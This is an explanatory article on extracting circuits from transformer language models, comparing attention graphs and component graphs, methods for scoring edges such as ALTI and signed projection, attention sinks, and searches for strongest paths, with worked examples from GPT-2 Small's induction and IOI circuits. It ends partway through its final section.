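# Extracting circuits from transformer attention graphs: cheap methods, full methods and how to choose

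## Circuits, and the graphs they are taken from

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given a text, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A circuit is a small part of such a network that carries out one behaviour, such as repeating a name that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. They extract circuits because a whole network is too large to understand at once. Even GPT-2 Small, the 2019 model on which they first tried many of their methods, has 117 million parameters.

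Circuit extraction represents the network as a graph of nodes and edges, then discards most of the edges. The result depends heavily on which graph is used. Two quite different graphs are common, and papers do not always make clear which one they use.

### What happens inside a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector that also encodes its position. In GPT-2 Small, each vector has 768 numbers. The residual stream starts as these vectors, one per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream at each position is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier components.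 After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

An attention head is the component that moves information between positions. At each position, it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, called the query, key and value. To get the attention weights for position 10, for example, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including 10, then rescales the results into positive numbers that sum to one. It uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values at those positions, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position 10. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

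Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which comes after the heads. It applies a nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it moves from there. Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. That output can enter through the later head's query or key, which changes where the head attends, or through its value, which changes what the head moves. Much of the difficulty in interpreting attention comes from this distinction.

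### The attention graph

The first graph comes from the attention weights of a single run of the model on a prompt. Each token position has a node in every layer, and there is an edge wherever a head at one position attended to another. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) set out this construction in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, averaging the weights over the heads of each layer and adding an edge from each position to itself to represent the residual stream. *Attention Flows* (2020) applies a similar graph to the language model BERT, working backwards from the position that feeds the classifier.

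An attention graph is specific to one prompt, and its number of possible edges grows with the square of the prompt's length. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens. Each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so each head has 105 possible edges, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have 15,120 in total. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, the total is about 72 million.

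The graph leaves out the MLPs, which act within a single position, but they are fairly easy to add. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) includes the MLP as an extra edge within each position and weights each edge by how much it contributed to the sum at its destination. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026) builds on this work by constructing such a graph for each prediction of a music model.

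More fundamentally, an edge records that a query matched a key, but not which earlier components produced them. The graph merges all the information entering a position into one node, whether it affects how much a later head attends there or supplies the content that head moves. Better edge weights do not separate these two roles. Ferrando and Voita, for example, treat the attention weights as constants for a given prompt, which simplifies the arithmetic but does not explain why heads attend where they do.

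Researchers use the term "attribution graph" for different kinds of graph, so it is safer to check what the nodes are than to rely on the name. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses it for a graph of token positions by layer. Other researchers use it for graphs whose nodes are learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that stand for a concept.

### The component graph

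In the component graph, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines an edge as a connection through which one component reads an output that another wrote to the residual stream. Any component can read from any earlier one, so the full graph is the same for every prompt. How much each edge matters varies between prompts, and researchers usually average it over a dataset of prompts that all call for the same behaviour.

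The size of the graph depends on how finely one divides the model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, of which their search kept 68 for one arithmetic-like task. They treat each head as having three separate inputs, for query, key and value, as do Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Each of these inputs can read from the token embedding and from the 13 components of each earlier layer. Adding the inputs of the MLPs and the final output brings the total to 32,491 edges. With a single input per head, it would be 11,611. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code.

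The component graph leaves out positions. An edge between two heads stands for that connection at every position in the prompt, even though it may matter at only one. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how this affects edge rankings. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can cancel, so an important edge can rank low. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank an edge with one large effect. When they ranked edges in GPT-2 Small with and without cancellation, the top 1 percent of the two lists differed in 17.1 percent of their entries, compared with 3.9 percent for two samples of data ranked by the same method. Adding up small effects changed the ranking about as much as cancellation did. Circuits often consist of a few dozen or a few hundred edges taken from the top of the ranking, so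 these errors affect which edges are included.

Researchers can split the component graph by position, and those who trace circuits by hand often do. They then have to work with a graph many times larger and align the prompts so that a given position plays the same role in all of them.

### Induction

The simplest well-understood circuit completes repeated sequences. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model should continue with "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" the last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It takes two heads in different layers:

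1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "ley" it therefore attends to "Durs", and it adds to the stream there the information that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second "Durs". Its query matches keys that carry the mark "preceded by Durs", so it attends to the first "ley". It copies that token's identity to the current position and raises the logit for "ley".

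The second head uses the first head's output to compute its keys, so the first head must be in an earlier layer. The small models in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) are consistent with this. During training, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads, and models with one layer failed the task.

Both graphs record part of this mechanism. The attention graph contains a path (an unbroken chain of edges from an input token to the output) that runs from the first "Durs" to the first "ley" and on to the end of the prompt. The model moved "ley" along the last edge and used "Durs" only to find that position, but a reader could easily conclude from the path that the model carried "Durs" to the end. The component graph shows the correct connection, from the previous-token head to the key input of the induction head, but not which tokens were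 involved.

Larger models have many such heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. The test runs the model on a random sequence followed by a repeat of it, and counts a head if, on average, it puts more than 0.3 of its attention on the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. This tests the head's behaviour but does not establish how it finds its target. Olsson and colleagues are also careful about their broader thesis that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They had causal evidence for small attention-only models but mainly correlations for large ones.

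### Indirect object identification

The second example is larger and much messier. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small does this task, called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

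Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. They found it by working back from the output with path patching, a method that swaps in activations from another prompt along chosen routes. The circuit is easier to follow from input to output. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", S1+1 is the token after the first "John" (here "went"), IO is "Mary", and END is the final "to".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
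|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | mixed, mostly the names |

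At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has occurred before. The Induction Heads also detect this, by the two-step route above and with help from the Previous Token Heads, though here they do not predict a next token. Both groups write a signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. The S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and shifts their attention away from "John". The Name Movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. The S-Inhibition Heads send both the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence, and the position had more than twice the effect of the name.

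An attention graph of this sentence would contain an edge from END to the second "John" and another from END to "Mary". It would not show that the first edge's function is to direct the second, or that the information about "John" makes the model less likely to predict "John".

Among the remaining classes, Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 percent, because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, took over the job. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one of them except the first left performance good, but removing all those after the first destroyed it. The 26 heads therefore account for how attention routes the names, but most of the model's parameters are outside the circuit and still in use.

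### What a circuit has to show, and at what price

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for judging a circuit. Each relies on ablation, which removes the contribution of a component or edge by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on a different prompt.

- **Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the model's behaviour.
- **Completeness** is whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups.
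- **Minimality** is whether the behaviour needs every part of the circuit.

A circuit can do well on the first and badly on the second. The IOI circuit without its backup heads would be an example, since those heads do little until other heads are disabled.

A graph of attention weights shows none of these properties. Methods that extract a subgraph from one ordinary run of the model, here called single-pass methods, need little compute because they change nothing inside it. Interventional methods replace activations, or estimate the effect of replacing them, usually with values from a counterfactual prompt, which is changed just enough that the behaviour disappears or the answer is different. Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds to extract their routes for IOI, against the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues had reported for ACDC, their edge-by-edge search, on a batch of 50 examples. The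 two results support different claims, because the routes contain whatever contributed to the prediction, including heads that contribute to almost any prediction, while ACDC keeps the edges whose replacement affects the answer.

How much checking a claim needs depends on how strong the claim is. "This head attended to Mary" needs one run and no intervention. "The model needs this head to answer Mary" requires at least an ablation, and the backup heads show that even an ablation can mislead. A claim to have found the whole mechanism requires much more work, and the work grows with the model. The number of steps in ACDC rises in proportion to the number of edges, which is about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small and almost four million in CodeLlama-13B.

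## Scoring attention edges from one forward pass

Even a short prompt gives GPT-2 Small thousands of attention edges, and a low-compute method has to discard nearly all of them. To decide which to keep, it scores each edge using only activations from a single forward pass. Existing scores differ in how much of the attention head's computation they include.

For a head at position i, that arithmetic is a sum over the positions j that it can see:

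output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the head's input at position j, α_ij is the attention weight, v_j = x_j W_V + b_V is the value vector, and W_O is the output matrix, which the head applies last. Each edge therefore adds α_ij f(x_j) to the residual stream. All the scores below treat α_ij as fixed.

### The raw attention weight

The crudest score is the attention weight α_ij. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) uses it to prune the attention edges in a tool that draws a forward pass of GPT-2 as a graph. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) points out that ranking edges this way assumes that all the transformed vectors have about the same length and point in about the same direction as the output. The paper found both assumptions badly wrong in Llama 3.1 8B.

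Researchers disputed whether attention weights explain anything before most of the work on circuits. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the effect of deleting the word. On movie reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the words in the same order. They also looked for different weights that gave the same prediction, and usually found them. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output barely changed.

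Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second experiment. They argued that a trained part of the model produces the weights, so replacing them by hand for each example does not create a rival model, and that the existence of alternative weights shows only that attention is not the sole possible explanation. They also trained complete rival models and gave the resulting weights to a simple word-by-word classifier. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on movie reviews was 0.700, compared with 0.905 using the original weights. The original weights also did much better on two other datasets, but the two sets did equally well on a fourth, about anaemia.

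Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention to find which input words matter when other methods exist for that purpose. This is a good objection to attention heatmaps, but it has less force against circuit extraction, where we also need to know where information moved and can use a rough ranking if an intervention checks the result. The experiments also transfer only partly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that they mostly concerned classifiers rather than models that predict the next token. Still, they make it hard to defend a large attention weight alone as evidence of importance.

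### Including what the edge carries

The next score multiplies the attention weight by the length of the value vector, α_ij‖v_j‖. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, use it because the model has already computed both factors. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, it ranked edges better than the raw weight did, but the difference was so small that they think either score would have supported their main result.

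One weakness is that v_j has not yet passed through the output matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Katz and Belinkov found evidence that this matters by converting head outputs into vocabulary scores, as the model does with its final residual stream. Before the output matrix, a head's 50 top-scoring tokens were unrelated to those of the whole attention block. After it, the two sets overlapped, and the overlap grew with depth before dropping near the final layer.

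Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score each edge by the length of the vector it adds, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. In BERT, many heads attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the separators contribute little because their transformed vectors, f(x_j), are short where their weights are high (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary words showed almost no such relation. In a translation model, the score also agreed better than raw weights with human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0 percent with the new score and 29.8 percent with raw weights.

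To score a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from all its heads and then take the length of the sum. If they added the lengths instead, two heads that cancel each other would count as two large contributions.

### Proximity to the sum

Length says nothing about direction, so a long vector can score highly even if it has little to do with the result. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced a score that takes direction into account, as part of a method called ALTI. Let y be the sum of all the vectors arriving at a node, including the residual stream, and let z be one of them. Then

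proximity(z, y) = max(−‖z − y‖₁ + ‖y‖₁, 0)

and the importance of z is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors in the sum. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector equal to y gets the maximum, ‖y‖₁. A zero vector gets nothing, and neither does any vector that is further from y than zero is.

They chose absolute values because a few dimensions of the stream have very large entries, which would dominate the score if squared. Choosing absolute values over squares matters less than including direction at all. In one test, they deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of BERT's prediction fell. On short movie-review sentences, the average fall was 0.134 with the length score, 0.300 with a proximity score based on squares, and 0.317 with the final version, which uses absolute values.

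Ferrando and Voita use this score for their information flow routes. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each block by an amount that depends on the whole vector. They treat that amount as a constant for the given prompt, which lets them split the head's output into one term per edge.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a signed alternative, the projection ⟨z, y⟩/‖y‖². The scores sum to one over all the edges, and an edge that works against the result gets a negative score. They tested the projection on four models of seven or eight billion parameters by zeroing the value vectors of selected tokens. It identified both important and unimportant tokens better than raw weights and length-based scores did. They did not compare it with the proximity score, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

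### A worked case

Suppose a head at the last token of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" divides its attention among three tokens. To keep the example small, each vector has two entries, the output matrix doubles the first and halves the second, and we ignore the residual stream.

| Token | α | v | f(x) | αf(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.70 | (−0.05, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.07, 0) |
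| Mary | 0.18 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.36, 0) |
| store | 0.12 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.12) |

The sum y is (0.29, 0.12), so ‖y‖₁ is 0.41. The vector for "Mary" is 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19 away from y, so its proximity is 0.41 − 0.19 = 0.22. "Store" is 0.29 away, so its proximity is 0.12. "When" is 0.48 away, which is more than 0.41, so its proximity is zero.

| Score | When | Mary | store |
|---|---|---|---|
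| Attention weight | **0.70** | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Weight × value length | 0.035 | 0.18 | **0.24** |
| Length of transformed vector | 0.07 | **0.36** | 0.12 |
| Proximity, as a share | 0 | **0.65** | 0.35 |
| Signed projection | −0.21 | **1.06** | 0.15 |

The raw weight ranks "When" first, although that token adds almost nothing. Multiplying by the length of the value vector corrects this but ranks "store" first, because it leaves out the effect of the output matrix. The other three scores all rank "Mary" first. A search that kept only the top-scoring edge would start from a different token under each of the first three scores.

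### Attention sinks

The token "When" in this example behaves like an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks across models that predict the next token, even small ones. Sinks arise partly because attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token provides useful information. They did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention lacked this constraint. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a convenient place for the excess attention because every later position can attend to it and it can attend only to itself.

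A large attention weight on a sink token does little harm because the token's value vector is short. A head's output can be no longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths, so, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) argues, a head that attends mainly to short vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that sink value vectors were 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

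In an attention graph scored by raw weights, sinks appear as strong edges from almost every position to the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but made up only 0.142 of the output by their signed score. Multiplying attention by the length of the residual stream, instead of the length of the value vector, would make the sink look even more important. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first position grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer.

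The simplest way to handle attention sinks is to delete every edge to the first token, as Manvi and Tajreen do, but this misses sinks at other positions. Ferrando and Voita found that in Llama 2 the first full stop in a text is often a sink too, even when it only marks an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

Deleting sinks may also remove something the model uses. The value vectors of sinks tend to point slightly away from those of other tokens, and when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sinks' vectors towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. The two researchers suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up when a head spreads a little attention over many tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites work arguing that the sink also holds global information about the input. It seems reasonable to leave sinks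 out of a drawing of the graph, but not to conclude that the model can do without them.

### Vectors that cancel, and MLPs

Large vectors that cancel are a problem for every score. Suppose a node receives three one-dimensional contributions, 10, −9 and 1, which sum to 2. The length score ranks the first two far above the third. The proximity score gives the first two zero, because they are 8 and 11 away from the sum, and assigns all the importance to the third. The signed projection gives 5, −4.5 and 0.5, which shows that the first two oppose each other. We can't tell from any of these scores which edge the prediction needs, and removing the 10 would change the sum far more than removing the 1. A warning sign is a node whose incoming vectors are much longer than their sum.

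MLPs also complicate these scores. Attention scores track what a head moved, but one MLP may have changed the content before the head moved it, and another may change it afterwards. An edge from "Mary" could carry the name itself or only the information that a name appeared there. In the graph that Ferrando and Voita use, MLP edges record how much each MLP added but not what it did. They also tend to score higher than attention-head edges, partly because the method splits each attention block into many small pieces but keeps each MLP whole. Using one threshold for both therefore favours MLPs.

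*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) accounts for the whole layer by zeroing one token's value vector and measuring how much the layer's output changes at other positions. This captures the MLP's effect, but it is an intervention and needs a separate calculation for each token.

### Rollout and flow

An edge score covers one layer, and information usually passes through many. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to combine them. Both start from their attention graph, with W as the matrix of a layer's averaged weights and the identity matrix I for the edges from each position to itself:

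A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. This is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to the output and adding up the products. Attention flow instead treats the weights as capacities and computes the maximum flow between the output and each input token. A path with weights 0.5 and 0.2 counts as 0.1 in rollout, but in flow it can carry 0.2, its smallest weight.

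Attention flow takes much more computation than attention rollout. "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" estimates that running time grows with dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. With 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, these expressions equal 12 million and 144 trillion.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. The paper compares their scores with a reference obtained by replacing each input word with a blank and measuring the effect on the right answer. In the last layer, raw attention had a correlation of 0.29 with this reference, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. On a larger pretrained sentiment model, where the reference was gradients instead, all three correlated weakly, with raw attention at 0.09, rollout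 at 0.13 and flow at 0.14.

Those models let every position attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would be biased towards the start of the text in models where positions attend only to earlier tokens. Attention sinks make this bias severe. If every later position gives the first token 70 percent of its attention, the share left for all other tokens is multiplied by 0.65 in each layer. After 12 layers, rollout would assign 99.4 percent of the total to the first token, whatever the prompt.

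ALTI, a later method, keeps the multiplication but replaces the weights with proximity scores, which also removes the assumption that attention and the residual connection always matter equally. In the word-deletion test on BERT, the average fall in probability was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for rollout combined with the length score, and 0.317 for ALTI. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI cannot explain why a model outputs one answer rather than another, because it measures contributions to the final vector and not to any particular output. For the sentence about the store, it could not separate what favours "Mary" from what favours "John".

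Rollout, flow and ALTI all produce one number per input token, which is useful for a heatmap but doesn't identify the heads and edges in a circuit. To find their routes, Ferrando and Voita therefore kept ALTI's edge score but followed individual edges back from the output instead of multiplying scores across layers.

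## Searching the scored graph for short paths and small subgraphs

Once every edge has a score, a search decides which edges to keep. The searches in this section keep only edges that connect to the position where the model gives its answer. Taking the highest-scoring edges in the whole graph does not work well, because a head can move a lot of information to a position that nothing later uses.

A small graph shows how they differ. Suppose the answer position attends to five earlier positions, with weight 0.6 on p and 0.1 on each of q1, q2, q3 and q4. One layer down, p attends to an input token X with weight 0.5 and to two other tokens with weight 0.25 each, while each q attends only to a token Y, with weight 1.0. We leave out the residual connection to keep the arithmetic short.

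### The strongest single path

The simplest search finds the path with the largest product of weights. We can list every path in a graph this small, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For larger graphs, we can give each edge a length of −log(weight) and run a standard shortest-path algorithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the shortest path is also the path with the largest product. Weights between 0 and 1 give lengths of zero or more, which these algorithms require.

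| Path | Product of weights | Length (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| answer → p → X | 0.6 × 0.5 = **0.30** | 0.51 + 0.69 = **1.20** |
| answer → p → either other token | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.51 + 1.39 = 1.90 |
| answer → any one q → Y | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 2.30 + 0 = 2.30 |

The procedure for a deeper graph is:

1. Give each edge its length, and drop edges with a weight of zero.
2. Set the distance of the answer node to zero and work down one layer at a time. For each node, add the length of each edge that reaches it to the distance of the node above, and store the smallest total and the edge that gave it.
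3. At the bottom, pick the input token with the smallest distance and follow the stored edges back up.

This visits each edge once, so the cost grows with the number of edges and not with the number of paths.

The strongest path ends at X, with a score of 0.30. If we instead sum all the paths to each token, as attention rollout does, Y scores highest, with 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. A single path is a poor summary when a token's influence reaches the answer by many weak routes. This may well be common in transformers, which have many heads per layer and many positions that can relay information.

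*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to gradients. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. By the chain rule, it equals the product of the local derivatives along each path from that input to the output, summed over all paths. Backpropagation computes this sum in one backward pass. Taking the maximum wherever backpropagation adds gives the path with the largest product instead, and the amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of edges.

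They used it on 670 sentences where BERT had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The strongest path from the subject ran mostly through the residual connection until the last layer, where it entered attention, and 76 percent of the gradient there went through the keys. A path of attention weights could not have shown this, because it does not distinguish keys from values.

The same backward pass, with another change to the arithmetic, gives the entropy of the paths, which measures how evenly the total is spread over them. This helps show whether one path can represent the rest. The small graph has seven paths, and their entropy is 1.85, the same as for about 6.4 equally strong paths, so the strongest path does not stand out much. Du and colleagues expected entropy to rise with task difficulty, but their experiments did not support this.

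The strongest path of raw attention weights can be nearly useless. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, found such paths with the procedure above, after averaging the heads and adding a residual connection. They then set every node off the paths to zero and measured how often the model still chose the right answer. Accuracy across seven tasks was between 47 and 65 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing and 52 to 60 percent for randomly chosen nodes. Setting most of a network to zero is a harsh test, but keeping the same number of nodes, chosen by gradients, gave at least 96 percent accuracy on every task.

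### Signed scores and the strongest k paths

Gradients and the signed projection can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. One solution is to use absolute values, which gives the path with the largest effect in either direction. To find the most positive path, a search can store both the largest and the smallest partial product at each node. Both are needed because a later edge with a negative score can turn the most negative product into the largest positive one.

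Cancellation is harder to deal with. If one path contributes 5 and another −5, they may rank first and second by size but cancel out. So for signed scores we usually want a list of the strongest paths, not just one.

In an earlier paper, *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) made such lists by brute force for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They measured how the subject's number (singular or plural) affected the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. They then split this effect into paths through the network's internal gates and ranked them all, up to 41,561 for the longest type of sentence.

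The same path ranked first in every type of sentence. It accounted for 33 to 47 percent of the total positive effect when the verb directly followed the subject, but only 3 to 7 percent in the longest sentences. When a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, that noun's strongest path ran through the same gates and pushed towards the wrong verb.

Lu and colleagues also tested the paths by fixing everything outside them at its average value. With only the subject's main path left, the model chose the right verb about 70 percent of the time, compared with 87 to 96 percent for the full model. Removing only the intervening noun's path raised accuracy to 93 to 99 percent. So the main path matters far more than a 3 percent share suggests, but it isn't the whole mechanism.

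Listing every path is impossible in BERT, where even a sentence of about ten words has at least 100 billion paths at the level of attention heads. Lu and colleagues therefore built each path greedily. They started with an input word and the output, which together represent all the paths between them. In each layer, they added the node that kept the most influence, summed over all the paths through it and the nodes already chosen. Because each step adds up all the paths that remain open, this method is less likely to miss a token like Y than a search for the strongest edge.

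These are the gradient-based paths that kept accuracy at 96 percent or higher. At the finer level of heads, about three quarters of their nodes were residual connections, so a real attention graph should include these, although our small one does not. But a subgraph can be accurate without reproducing the model's behaviour. On one task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", the intact model was right 73 percent of the time and the reduced model 99 percent. Lu and colleagues had chosen the nodes for their influence towards the right answer, so the reduction also removed much of what misled the full model.

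A greedy search may also miss the strongest path, and for these scores the shortest-path method cannot replace it. A gradient describes only tiny changes, so both papers average it over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline and the real input. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use the same quantity. The contribution of a path p is

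C_p = Σ_t w_t (x − x′) J_1(t) J_2(t) … J_L(t)

where t runs over the series of inputs, w_t is the weight of each one, x and x′ are the real and baseline values at the start of the path, and J_l(t) is the derivative of one unit on the path with respect to the unit before it. Apart from numerical error, the contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

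The shortest-path method doesn't work with the sum over t, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Suppose the series has two inputs, and two partial paths, A and B, meet at the same unit. A has the values 4 and 0 for the two inputs, and B has 1 and 2. From that unit, one continuation multiplies the values by 1 and 0, and another by 0 and 3.

| | First continuation (1, 0) | Second continuation (0, 3) |
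|---|---|---|
| A (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| B (1, 2) | 1 | **6** |

A has the larger total so far, 4 against 3. A search that kept only A would find the path worth 4 and miss the one worth 6.

Complete Path Contribution, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses a best-first search instead:

1. Work backwards from the output. For each unit and each input in the series, record the largest absolute product that any continuation can reach.
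2. For each partial path, multiply its absolute value at each input by the recorded maximum and add up the results. No completion of that path can contribute more than this bound.
3. Keep the partial paths in a queue ordered by their bounds. Take the one with the highest bound, extend it by one unit in every possible way, and put the extensions back in the queue.
4. Enter each finished path with its exact absolute contribution. When a finished path comes to the front of the queue, nothing left can beat it, so return it. Stop after k paths.

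In the example, the recorded maxima are 1 and 3, so the bound is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 for A and 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 for B. The search therefore extends B first, finds paths with scores of 1 and 6, and returns the higher-scoring path without extending A.

The result is exact, but the search isn't guaranteed to be fast. It works well if the bounds are tight. On a 12-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found the strongest 100,000 of about 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop.

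In a three-layer version, fewer than 0.1 percent of the paths accounted for half the change in output, compared with about 1 percent of a layer's edges and nearly 10 percent of its neurons. The path description is less compact than these fractions suggest, because 0.1 percent of the network's roughly 1.6 billion paths is still about 1.6 million. The comparison with greedy methods is more useful. To collect the same strongest paths, a search that kept the most important edges in each layer had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested, and one that kept the most important neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many.

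The signs of the paths also mattered. Liu and colleagues examined one neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3", because its strong positive and negative downstream paths cancelled. They found something similar in a vision transformer, where paths through a head in each of two layers added little in total because their positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled.

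They also applied the path scores to a network fitted to recordings from the mouse retina. The network has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so there are only 256 channel-to-channel paths per cell, and they could score every one without a search. At one moment of peak firing, three paths were enough to reproduce the pattern of light that a cell responded to, with a correlation of 0.95. This result applies to the fitted network and only indirectly to the retina, because the network's predictions for that cell had a correlation of 0.57 with the recorded firing.

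The top-k search is not yet practical for language models. At the level of single neurons, the derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 Small would take 2.5 terabytes. Grouping neurons into heads reduces the number of nodes but makes it harder to compute tight bounds. For now, low-compute searches on language models collect a subgraph, without guaranteeing that they find the strongest paths.

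### Walking back from the answer

In September 2026, Manvi and Tajreen, of Aquin Labs, published a particularly simple way to collect one:

1. Score every attention edge in every layer and head by its weight times the length of the value vector. Leave out edges to the first token and from a position to itself.
2. At the answer position, keep the 15 incoming edges with the highest scores.
3. Move to the tokens that those edges came from, and keep the top 15 incoming edges of each.
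4. Stop after four hops.

On our small graph, a walk that kept two edges per node would keep p and one of the four tied q's. It would then keep both important tokens, X and Y, and one of the two other tokens, but Y would lose three of its four routes.

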